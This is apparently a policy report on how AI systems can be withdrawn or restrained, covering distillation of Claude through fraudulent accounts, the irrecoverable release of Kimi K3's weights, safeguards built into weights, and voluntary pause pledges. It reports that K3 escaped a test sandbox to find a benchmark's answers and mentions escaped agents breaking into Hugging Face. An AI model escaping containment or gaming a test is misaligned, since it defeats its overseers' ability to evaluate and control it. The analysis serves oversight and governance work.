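On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of getting past these controls. It alleged that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and trained their own models on the answers.

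| Company | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic says the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, coordination of tools |

Besides collecting ordinary answers, DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which gave DeepSeek worked examples to train on. It also allegedly had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, and such grades can serve as the scores in a reinforcement learning run. Used this way, Claude helps build a rival model, even though each question looks harmless on its own.

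The companies reached Claude through commercial resellers, which ran networks of accounts across Anthropic's own service and its cloud partners. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Across all three campaigns, accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, no more than a busy programmer might make. The campaigns could be recognized only by their pattern of tens of thousands of similar prompts, sent from hundreds of accounts and aimed at the same narrow skill.

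None of the three companies had replied publicly or to journalists when TechInformed reported the accusation. Anthropic based its attribution on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it did not publish the underlying records. The accusation has some outside support. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its restrictions and collected its models' outputs. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its report to argue for chip export controls it already favoured.

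It is also uncertain how much the companies gained. Anthropic says their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models but does not measure how much. A company that distils another's model still needs chips, engineers and a capable model of its own to train, and it acquires only the abilities that its questions bring out. Developers also routinely distil their own models into smaller versions. Anthropic objects to the false accounts and the competition, and Fortune (2026) presented the boundary between theft and normal industry practice as an open question.

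Withdrawing the original model stops the supply of new answers, which matters to a company distilling it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, presumably because the answers were better. But a company can still train on answers it has already stored, without further access to Claude. Fable 5 was public for three days before the suspension, long enough for a well-prepared network to start collecting answers. Any answers it collected would have remained usable during the 19 days when nobody could reach the model.

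Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that sends suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8, so distillers who are caught still get answers, but weaker ones. The company now also refuses requests to reproduce a model's internal reasoning in full and offers a summary instead. It shares technical signs of distillation with other laboratories and cloud providers, which should make it harder for distillers to move between companies. If a distiller publishes the weights of the model it has trained, closing its accounts no longer limits who can use that model.

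## Kimi K3 and why open weights cannot be recalled

Moonshot AI, one of the three companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, published the weights of its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. By Moonshot's own tests, K3 can do a good deal of AI research and engineering. Moonshot can no longer withdraw it, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model for as long as they can pay for the hardware. Running one copy for a year costs roughly an engineer's salary, but running a thousand research agents would cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

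### From hosted service to public file

Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and promised in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* to release the full weights by 27 July. During those eleven days, it could have withdrawn K3 as completely as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, by refusing requests at its own servers. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot did limit access three days after the launch, when it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

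The weights then appeared on Hugging Face as a 1.56 terabyte (TB) download, which takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The newsletter Interconnected noted that anyone with enough computing power could now run the model "without interacting with its maker". A weights file contains only numbers, so any check on who is using it would have to be in the software that runs it, and users can edit that software.

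Other companies offered K3 on the first day. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, most of them charging Moonshot's own price. In *Kimi K3 from day zero*, the hosting company Umans AI describes how it served the model without a partner deal. NVIDIA offered K3 as a trial service.

Outside developers also began to change K3. The team behind vLLM, an open-source program for running models, released software for K3 the day the weights came out. The firm Inferact published a small companion model that drafts several tokens at a time for K3 to check. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), this raised single-user speed from 118 to 370 tokens per second. An independent programmer rewrote one of Moonshot's published routines to run better on older chips, and within a day the vLLM team had tested the rewrite on newer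 chips. None of these people needed Moonshot's permission, and their improvements would still work if Moonshot closed.

Compressed versions followed. They store each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but makes the model less accurate. The smallest version described in Unsloth's *Kimi K3* takes 594 gigabytes (GB), 62% less than the original. Its "top-1 accuracy" is about 78.9%, apparently the share of cases in which its first choice of next token matches the original model's. AtomicChat's *Kimi K3 GGUF* offers further compressed versions for download. These files would remain available if Moonshot deleted its own page.

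The licence permits derivatives, which are models made by training K3 further. The most powerful known derivative is Moonshot's own Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, again after about twelve days as a hosted model.

Nobody knows how many copies of K3 exist. Moonshot's model card for K3 has no download figure, and a download count would be a poor guide anyway. One company may download a model a hundred times, while another may copy a single download to a hundred machines.

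### What Moonshot can still do

Moonshot keeps control of its own servers, its own Hugging Face page and its future models.

| What Moonshot can do | What continues anyway |
|---|---|
| Delete its copy from Hugging Face | Downloaded copies and other people's compressed versions |
| Stop its own hosted service | Hosting by other companies and private use |
| Write stricter terms for later models | K3, under the terms that came with it |
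| Refuse commercial agreements to large hosting businesses | Smaller hosts, private users and hosts that ignore the licence |
| Publish a safer successor | K3 itself, for anyone who prefers it |

The licence gives Moonshot some influence over large hosts. As Willison quotes it, a business that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to use K3 commercially. Interconnected called this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. If the agreements let Moonshot end them, Moonshot could ask many of the largest hosts to stop offering K3 and sue those that refused.

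This power was meant to bring in money and would work badly as a safety measure. A company that uses K3 for its own research is not selling access to a model, so the clause does not cover it. The published conditions also do not prevent people from using K3 as a research agent. Moonshot can change the terms only for later models, as it did for K3 after K2's licence had asked large commercial users to display the model's name. NVIDIA's page for K3 still refers to a "Modified MIT" licence, a name Moonshot had dropped, so a user may not see the right terms.

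*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 came under scrutiny in August after it escaped a test sandbox to look for a benchmark's answers online. On its own servers, Moonshot could pause the model and add monitoring, as OpenAI did with its long-running research model. It could also train the fault out of a later version. But because Moonshot had already released the weights, it could not make other people pause their copies, install a monitor or switch to the repaired version.

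### The hardware for one copy

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Most of them take up 4 bits, or half a byte, each. If all of them did, the total would be 1.4 TB. The actual download is larger, and Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured it at 1,560.94 GB.

The storage format accounts for the difference. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, the compressed weights are stored in groups of 32. Each group has its own scaling factor, which adds roughly 0.09 TB if the factor takes one byte. Moonshot also left some parts of the model at higher precision, including the attention layers, which relate each word to the others. These parts probably account for the remaining 0.07 TB. Moonshot's figure of 2.8 trillion parameters is therefore consistent with the file that outsiders downloaded.

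K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token. Almost every layer has 896 groups of weights, called experts, and a small router picks 16 of them for each token. This reduces computation but saves little memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be kept ready.

| Server with eight chips | Total memory | Servers used for one copy of K3 |
|---|---|---|
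| NVIDIA H100 | 640 GB | 4 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 1,128 GB | 2 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2,304 GB | 1 |

A B300 chip has 288 GB of memory, according to vLLM (2026), so eight can hold the weights with about 740 GB left over. The running model needs some of that space for the text it is working on. vLLM says the model barely fits, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for efficient service. vLLM's *Kimi K3* lists two H200 servers as a verified setup. Hyperstack's engineers got K3 working on 32 H100s the day after its release, although the official instructions did not list that chip.

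Compression reduces the hardware requirement further. Unsloth reports in *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6* that its 594 GB version ran on four B200 chips at 36 tokens per second. That version would just fit in the memory of a single H100 server. AtomicChat ran a 1.2 TB version on ordinary processors, without AI chips. Someone could do this on a large conventional server, though it would probably be too slow for most research.

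SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives rental prices of $2.26 to $3.00 per B300 chip per hour. An eight-chip server would cost $18 to $24 an hour, or about $158,000 to $210,000 a year. Hyperstack's 32 older chips cost $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. A university department, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could afford these prices.

### The cost of a thousand research agents

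One running copy can serve many agents at once, because the chips process their requests together. The number depends on how the agents work. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps a day, and at each step it rereads 100,000 tokens of its notes and code, reads 2,000 new tokens and writes 1,000. It would process 103 million tokens a day, nearly all of which it has seen before.

SemiAnalysis measured 6,083 total tokens per second per B300 chip on coding-agent work. That count appears to include text that the model rereads. At that rate, one eight-chip server could support about 40 such agents, and a thousand agents would need about 25 servers. Renting those servers would cost $4 million to $5 million a year if they ran at full capacity day and night.

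The agents' experiments would cost more than running the agents. If each agent also had one B300 for training and testing models, the thousand extra chips would cost another $20 million to $26 million, bringing the total to roughly $24 million to $32 million a year.

The real cost could be several times higher. In Anthropic's April experiment, the Claude agents used about $22.50 of computing power per hour of work. A thousand agents working at that rate all year would cost nearly $200 million. The gap probably comes partly from the price of Claude and partly from heavier experiments. Frontier research, in which a single training run may occupy thousands of chips, would cost even more.

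K3 is therefore much easier to obtain than to use at large scale. Anyone can store it on a cheap disk, and thousands of organisations could afford to run it. Far fewer could run the 30,000 agents that Anthropic counted on its internal platform in August, which would take about 36,000 chips under the less demanding assumptions above. Moonshot itself ran short of capacity within three days of launching K3, although it had the weights and a strong incentive to serve paying customers.

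People can also rent K3 by the token. At launch, Moonshot's hosted service charged $0.30 per million cached input tokens, $3 per million new input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, the agent described above would cost $51 a day, and its owner would need chips only for its experiments. But the host could close the owner's account. A user is safe from withdrawal only if they control both the weights and enough hardware to run them, which is why some proposals focus on chips.

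### What K3 can do in AI research

The model card includes two benchmarks that resemble the work of a research agent. In PostTrainBench, an agent must improve a small language model by training it further. MLS-Bench-Lite has 30 tasks in which an agent tries to invent machine-learning methods that work beyond the case it tested, with a five-hour limit. The card also covers long software-engineering projects, including SWE-Marathon.

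| Model | Weights | PostTrainBench | MLS-Bench-Lite | SWE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 41.4 | 49.9 | 35.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 36.6 | 48.3 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 34.6 | 46.2 | 39.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 34.1 | 42.8 | 40.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 34.3 | 40.4 | 13.0 |

K3 comes second to Fable 5 on both research benchmarks, ahead of Opus 4.8, the model Anthropic sends researchers to when it blocks their requests to Fable 5. If these scores are right, a blocked researcher with enough hardware could switch to K3 and lose little performance.

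These results call for some caution, partly because Moonshot ran many of the tests itself, including K3's on both research benchmarks. For PostTrainBench, it used H20 chips for K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but took the other three models' scores from official results on H100s. The H20 is slower at training, so K3 might do better on H100s. Fable 5's scores may also understate its ability. Its classifiers redirected 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks to a weaker model. Anthropic's restriction on frontier AI development could have had the same effect on the research benchmarks, but the card gives no such figure for them.

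Moonshot's account of its own research is harder to check but more informative. The company writes that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimisation. Kernels are the low-level routines that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, and faster ones make training and inference cheaper. K3 had therefore helped to build itself before Moonshot published it. In a separate test, several models had up to 24 hours to speed up four such routines. K3 performed about as well as Fable 5 and much better than Opus 4.8. K3 also built a compiler, a program that translates code for the chip, which Moonshot used to train a small language model.

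Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro goes further. Over 167 assignments, it developed software to make a simulated human body walk. At first the figure collapsed within seconds. K3.1 Pro read the results of its experiments, diagnosed failures and revised the controller until the figure walked for 11.2 seconds. When changing the reward did not improve the arm movements, it stopped and ran a different experiment to study the simulator. The example shows judgement that research agents often lack, though Moonshot chose it.

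A model also needs a scaffold, but scaffolds are easy to obtain. K3 scored 72.9 on Moonshot's in-house coding test with Moonshot's own scaffold and 73.7 with Anthropic's Claude Code, so it does not seem to depend on a particular scaffold. Unsloth's page includes instructions for connecting a compressed K3 running on a user's own machine to Hermes, a general agent program. The research loop in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* is short enough for anyone to copy.

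凤凰网科技's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026), from the technology desk of a Chinese news site, reports that Moonshot released AgentEnv, a sandbox system for training agents in large numbers, along with the model. AgentEnv can save an agent's environment, restore it, or split it into several copies for trying different approaches. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* lists high-performance kernels and communication software in the same release. Together, these tools provide much of the software a laboratory would need to run K3 as a research agent and improve it through training.

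The model card's scores come from general coding scaffolds, so they do not show what K3 could do with a scaffold designed for research. They also do not show whether K3 can produce research that experts accept, which Opus 4.8 failed to do in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months. Neither estimate measures the gap in AI research ability.

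K3's results vary a good deal between tests. On MLS-Bench-Lite, it was 1.6 points behind Fable 5, which had come out five weeks earlier. It did much worse in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that government agencies designed. According to TechInformed, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. The later steps are harder, so these averages probably understate the real gap. K3's results probably differ between the two tests partly because developers can train for well-known public benchmarks, but find it harder to prepare for tests that agencies run themselves.

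The gap between closed and open models limits what a government gains by withdrawing a closed one. If an open model catches up in four to seven months, the withdrawal delays wide access to that ability by about that long, and the government cannot then withdraw the open model. But the gap also leaves time to prepare, because tests of today's closed models give a fair idea of what open ones will be able to do by next spring.

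The gap could also widen or narrow. METR's estimate of Anthropic's faster progress suggests that the company's research agents may help it pull ahead. But K3 already speeds up Moonshot's work and is available to every other laboratory. Epoch and the UK institute compared open models only with closed ones they could test, and developers' unreleased models may be further ahead.

### Safeguards built into the weights

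A developer cannot supervise a published model, so it can only try to make the weights themselves less dangerous. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because anyone with the weights can retrain it to comply. Researchers have tried three stronger methods.

Data filtering removes dangerous material before training, so the model never learns it. Unlearning adjusts a trained model's weights to suppress particular knowledge. Tamper-resistant training also simulates attempts to restore that knowledge and adjusts the weights until those attempts fail.

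Filtering training data has produced the most durable results. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons and then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

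Unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had been trained to forget a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models then recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining. Tamper-resistant training is meant to prevent this kind of recovery, and Tamirisa, Bharathi, Phan and colleagues (2024) reported that their version withstood hundreds of steps of retraining. Later that year, Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the attack could defeat such defences.

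In a rare test on a model near the frontier, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the model. Constantin reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks on the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material left in and 33.3% for the original K3.

The extra training would have raised the score by 57.2 points, and the cuts prevented only 9.5 of them, about a sixth. Moonshot might have removed more hacking ability with a stricter filter. It also applied the filter late, because K3.1 Pro starts from K3, which had already learned a great deal. But the cuts most likely had a small effect because finding a flaw in a program mostly requires understanding programs, and the rest of the training improved that. The test measured K3.1 Pro as released, before anyone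 had tried to train the missing skills back in.

### Could a developer remove AI research ability?

The experiments on biology and hacking suggest, but do not prove, that a developer could not remove most of a model's AI research ability while keeping it good at programming. AI research looks more like hacking than like biological weapons. Much of the danger of biological weapons comes from specialised knowledge that a programmer never needs. A research agent mostly reads code, changes it, runs it and compares results, as any programming agent must.

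Suppose a developer filtered every paper about the learning rate out of a model's training data, and a user then asked the model to make training faster. The model could still find the setting in the code, try ten values and keep the best. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove the model's ability to run an experiment and read a number from a log, an ability people also use to speed up databases.

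Filtering would probably do more damage to the parts of research that depend on knowing the field. A model trained without text about machine learning might repeat old mistakes or overlook a standard method, and would probably do worse on MLS-Bench-Lite than on an ordinary coding test. But it could read the literature while it worked, as the filtered biology models could use information in a prompt. K3 can take in a million tokens, enough for about 50 research papers of 20,000 tokens each.

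A user could also train the missing knowledge back in. Material on machine learning is public and plentiful, unlike detailed instructions for biological weapons. Training K3 on 3 billion tokens, ten times the amount used in the biology attacks, would take about 520 hours on one chip performing a thousand trillion useful operations per second. At $3 an hour, that is about $1,600, or perhaps several thousand dollars after allowing for waste.

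Memory is a greater obstacle. A standard method of retraining all the weights needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 45 TB for K3, which would fill the memory of 20 B300 servers. Someone could use far less by training a small set of additional weights and leaving K3's own unchanged, although that might restore less. The work would also take skilled engineers. These obstacles would deter a hobbyist, but probably not a laboratory that already planned to run a thousand research agents.

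A developer could test this inference by training two models that differed only in whether their data included material on AI research. It would compare them on programming and research tasks, then give the filtered model a search tool and further training, and measure how quickly it caught up. The filter would be useful if research scores fell much further than programming scores and stayed low. It would still protect only against future models, because K3 is already public and its developers did not filter its training data this way.

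## Anthropic's dropped pause pledge and the problem of many laboratories

A laboratory that keeps its weights private can switch off its own research agents but cannot stop a rival from running similar ones. This was the main reason Anthropic gave in February 2026 for dropping its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards fell behind its models.

### What Anthropic promised before and after

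Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set safeguards for each level. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not provide the safeguards in time. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. If a model in training had already reached a level the company was not ready for, staff would lock down the weights, and senior executives would consider deleting them. In a footnote, Anthropic added that it would not relax these standards on the grounds that other companies' models were just as dangerous.

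Version 2.2, from May 2025, kept the promise to pause training. Anthropic also promised to withdraw a released model and replace it with a weaker one if there was no other way to protect the model, and to delete weights it could not secure. It expected to need these steps rarely. But a footnote now allowed for lower safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

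Version 3.0 made rivals' behaviour central to the commitment.

| Version | When Anthropic commits to pause or delay | How rivals affect the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards lag behind its models | No effect, except in an extreme emergency such as reckless development by a rogue state |
| 2.2, May 2025 | When a model needs safeguards that Anthropic cannot supply, even temporarily | Anthropic may lower the safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them |
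| 3.0, February 2026 | When it has a significant lead, or when all close rivals have strong safeguards and it does not | They determine whether the commitment applies |
| 3.4, July 2026 | In the same two cases | Same as in 3.0, but Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises delays only for "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must match them or delay.

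This leaves out the situation in which a close rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to stop then, though a race is probably most dangerous in that situation. The first case may also be rare, because laboratories keep their unreleased models secret, so clear evidence that nobody is close will be hard to get. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. That satisfied the policy's definition of "highly capable", assuming the July wording still applied. Whether Anthropic then had to delay depended on its own view of its lead, which outsiders cannot check.

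Version 3.0 also lacks specific instructions like the earlier ones on withdrawing a released model and deleting weights. But if Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must explain this in a published Risk Report, which the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. These reports must cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, although Anthropic may redact the public version.

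After readers questioned the new wording, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The sentence about strongly considering a pause appears in version 3.4 of the policy. Anthropic has since paused some of its work, including its riskier training environments in August. But a rival deciding whether to slow down gains little from knowing that Anthropic might do the same.

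### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. The first was that its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models appear before such studies finish. The second reason was that US politics had turned against regulation, and the third was that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible. On the third, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which considers security against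 the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

The last of these reasons is weaker than it looks. The old policy required Anthropic to pause if it could not provide the safeguards, and any company can pause. If the safeguards are difficult to provide, a pause might be very long and expensive, perhaps fatal to the business, but the promise could still be kept. Ambiguous thresholds do not require a weaker promise either, since Anthropic had dealt with doubtful cases by applying the stricter safeguards. Its case for dropping the pledge therefore depends mostly on whether pausing alone would make the world safer.

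The critics objected mainly that Anthropic had let people rely on the promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, defended the change. It noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had always warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. It also accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was bound to pause even if it did so alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A LessWrong commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding more than a dozen times, and that several had contrasted it with vaguer promises and told the commenter to hold the company to it.

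The documents support the critics on the early years. When it launched the policy in 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. That version allowed an exception for other developers' behaviour only in the case of an imminent global catastrophe, and only after Anthropic had consulted governments. The defence fits the 2025 version much better, because a footnote in that version described almost exactly the situation Anthropic later gave as its reason for the change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

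The change may have weakened trust in other laboratories' safety promises as well as damaging Anthropic's reputation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. A laboratory that will stop only if it believes others will too needs some reason to believe their promises. Anthropic gave rivals less reason to promise to stop when it dropped its own pledge over doubts that they would match it.

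### How much one laboratory can achieve

Suppose ten laboratories can each run a certain automated AI research system, and the world is safe from it only if all ten keep it switched off. If each laboratory has a 90% chance of keeping it off, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do is 0.9^10, or about 35%. To raise that chance to 90%, each laboratory would have to be about 99% reliable.

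In the second part of the model, if a laboratory four months ahead of the next stops alone, it delays the capability by at most about four months, because the second laboratory will then reach it. A shorter pause delays it by no more than the length of the pause. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models are also about four months behind. Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead follows similar reasoning, because it commits the company to use up its lead but not to fall behind.

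These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the laboratories decide independently. Without it, the chance that all ten stay off could be anywhere from zero to 90%, even with the same probability of 0.9 for each. It would be 90% if they all kept or broke a single agreement together. It would be zero if exactly one laboratory, equally likely to be any of the ten, always carried on because the other nine had left it the whole market. An agreement that links the laboratories' decisions could therefore help a great deal even if it made no single laboratory more reliable.

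A leading laboratory's decision can also change what others do. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy. They might have done so anyway, but the timing suggests some influence. A leader that stops releasing models also deprives rivals of outputs to distil and methods to copy, which could make the delay longer than its original lead. But a rival that sees the leader stop may hurry to take its place.

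The 35% figure also counts partial success as failure. If the ten laboratories would reach the capability one month apart, there is a 73% chance that the first three all hold back, which would delay the capability by at least three months. Three months could be enough to repair known security flaws or test a new monitoring system, though probably not to solve a basic research problem. The delay is useful only if someone does that work in the meantime, as Anthropic says it did when it put off training its next model.

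The problem can also get worse over time, because a laboratory has to keep deciding to leave a system off. If each of the ten laboratories had a 90% chance of holding out in each of two years, the chance that all of them held out for both years would be about 12%.

### The unilateralist's curse and published weights

Philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several people can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want a good outcome, but each may misjudge the action's value. If each acts on their own judgement, the action happens whenever at least one of them favours it, even if all the others think it harmful. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that one of them has overestimated the benefits.

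Publishing weights fits this description unusually well, because one publication makes the model available to everyone and nobody can reverse it. Suppose ten laboratories have equivalent models, publishing one would do one unit of harm overall, and each laboratory's estimate of that effect has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one unit. Each laboratory would have about a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication was beneficial, and the chance that at least one of the ten would do so is about 82%. If the ten voted and followed the majority, the chance of the same mistake would fall to about 0.2%.

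Publishing weights may be right despite the curse. If publication would do one unit of good and every laboratory had a veto, then with the same errors, all ten would agree to publish only about 18% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss this reversed case, in which one overly pessimistic person can block something valuable. They recommend that people in such situations talk to one another, or defer to the group's judgement or to a shared institution. The only laboratory that wants to publish should treat the others' reluctance as evidence that it may be mistaken.

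In practice, laboratories do not all want the same outcome, and their errors are not independent. Moonshot gained customers and attention from Kimi K3, so it may have had reasons to publish that others would not share. Talking to other laboratories would correct an honest mistake but would do little to resolve a difference in interests. Other companies also publish capable models, so Moonshot was not a lone optimist. Even Anthropic, which worries publicly about the misuse of such models, has "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to a statement quoted by Willison. The unilateralist's curse is more relevant to the first release that adds a dangerous ability than to a later model whose abilities are already public.

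A hosted research agent carries less of this risk because its developer can reverse the decision to deploy it. But if the agent discovers a better training method, one laboratory can still decide for everyone by publishing it.

### Attempts at joint restraint

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day, *Pacing the Frontier*, has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. The named signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By early August, the letter had 1,324 signatories.

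The letter proposed that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026), but it did not promise a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as intended for use if slowing down ever becomes necessary. People who disagree about whether it is necessary yet could therefore sign the same text, which probably helped it attract so many signatures. The letter did not specify who would decide when to use the tools.

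OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the staff letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI. The signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone, as Anthropic had argued in February.

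In the prisoner's dilemma of Axios' headline, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stop. If laboratories are in that position, they will need penalties as well as ways to check on one another, because each would still gain by breaking the agreement. If each would rather stop once it knew the others had stopped, reliable checks might be enough. The companies' support for the letter suggests that some of their leaders see the problem this second way, but signing a letter is much easier for a company than stopping.

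Amodei went further in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of development across the industry, and seek cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, posted "Dario is right", which does not commit xAI to anything.

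According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can hold back a release without an agreement. But a rival could still choose differently, and in the model of ten laboratories, one large company that carries on is enough to prevent complete success.

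The letter's signatories also needed help from a government whose president opposed slowing down. On the day he signed the voluntary White House Accord, Donald Trump rejected measures that would hold the industry back (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). A few days earlier, he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Competition with China is a common argument for this position, and it has some force because a purely American agreement would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek.

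An agreement with China could weaken that argument. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China, in its own statement, called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and the next exchange was due by November. Either government could use the incident channel to warn the other about escaped agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. But the channel would not oblige either government to switch anything off, and talks about "super intelligence" could remain general for years.

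Since October, companies have made more visible progress on outside evaluation than on coordinating their pace. METR has completed an assessment inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside organisations. Anthropic set its 14-day waiting period alone and only for its own work. As far as the public record shows, no two leading laboratories have agreed to stop a research system at the same time. Evaluators can report on a company that admits them, but they cannot tell Anthropic whether a laboratory that has not admitted them is still training. Finding that out would probably require evidence from the chips used for training.

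## The AI Kill Switch Act and other legal powers to stop a system

A company can abandon a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did in February. A law could hold every developer in its jurisdiction to the same rule, but in December 2026 the United States had no law designed to stop an AI system. State AI laws require reports, assessments or disclosure, as Perez notes, but don't give anyone the power to interrupt a running system.

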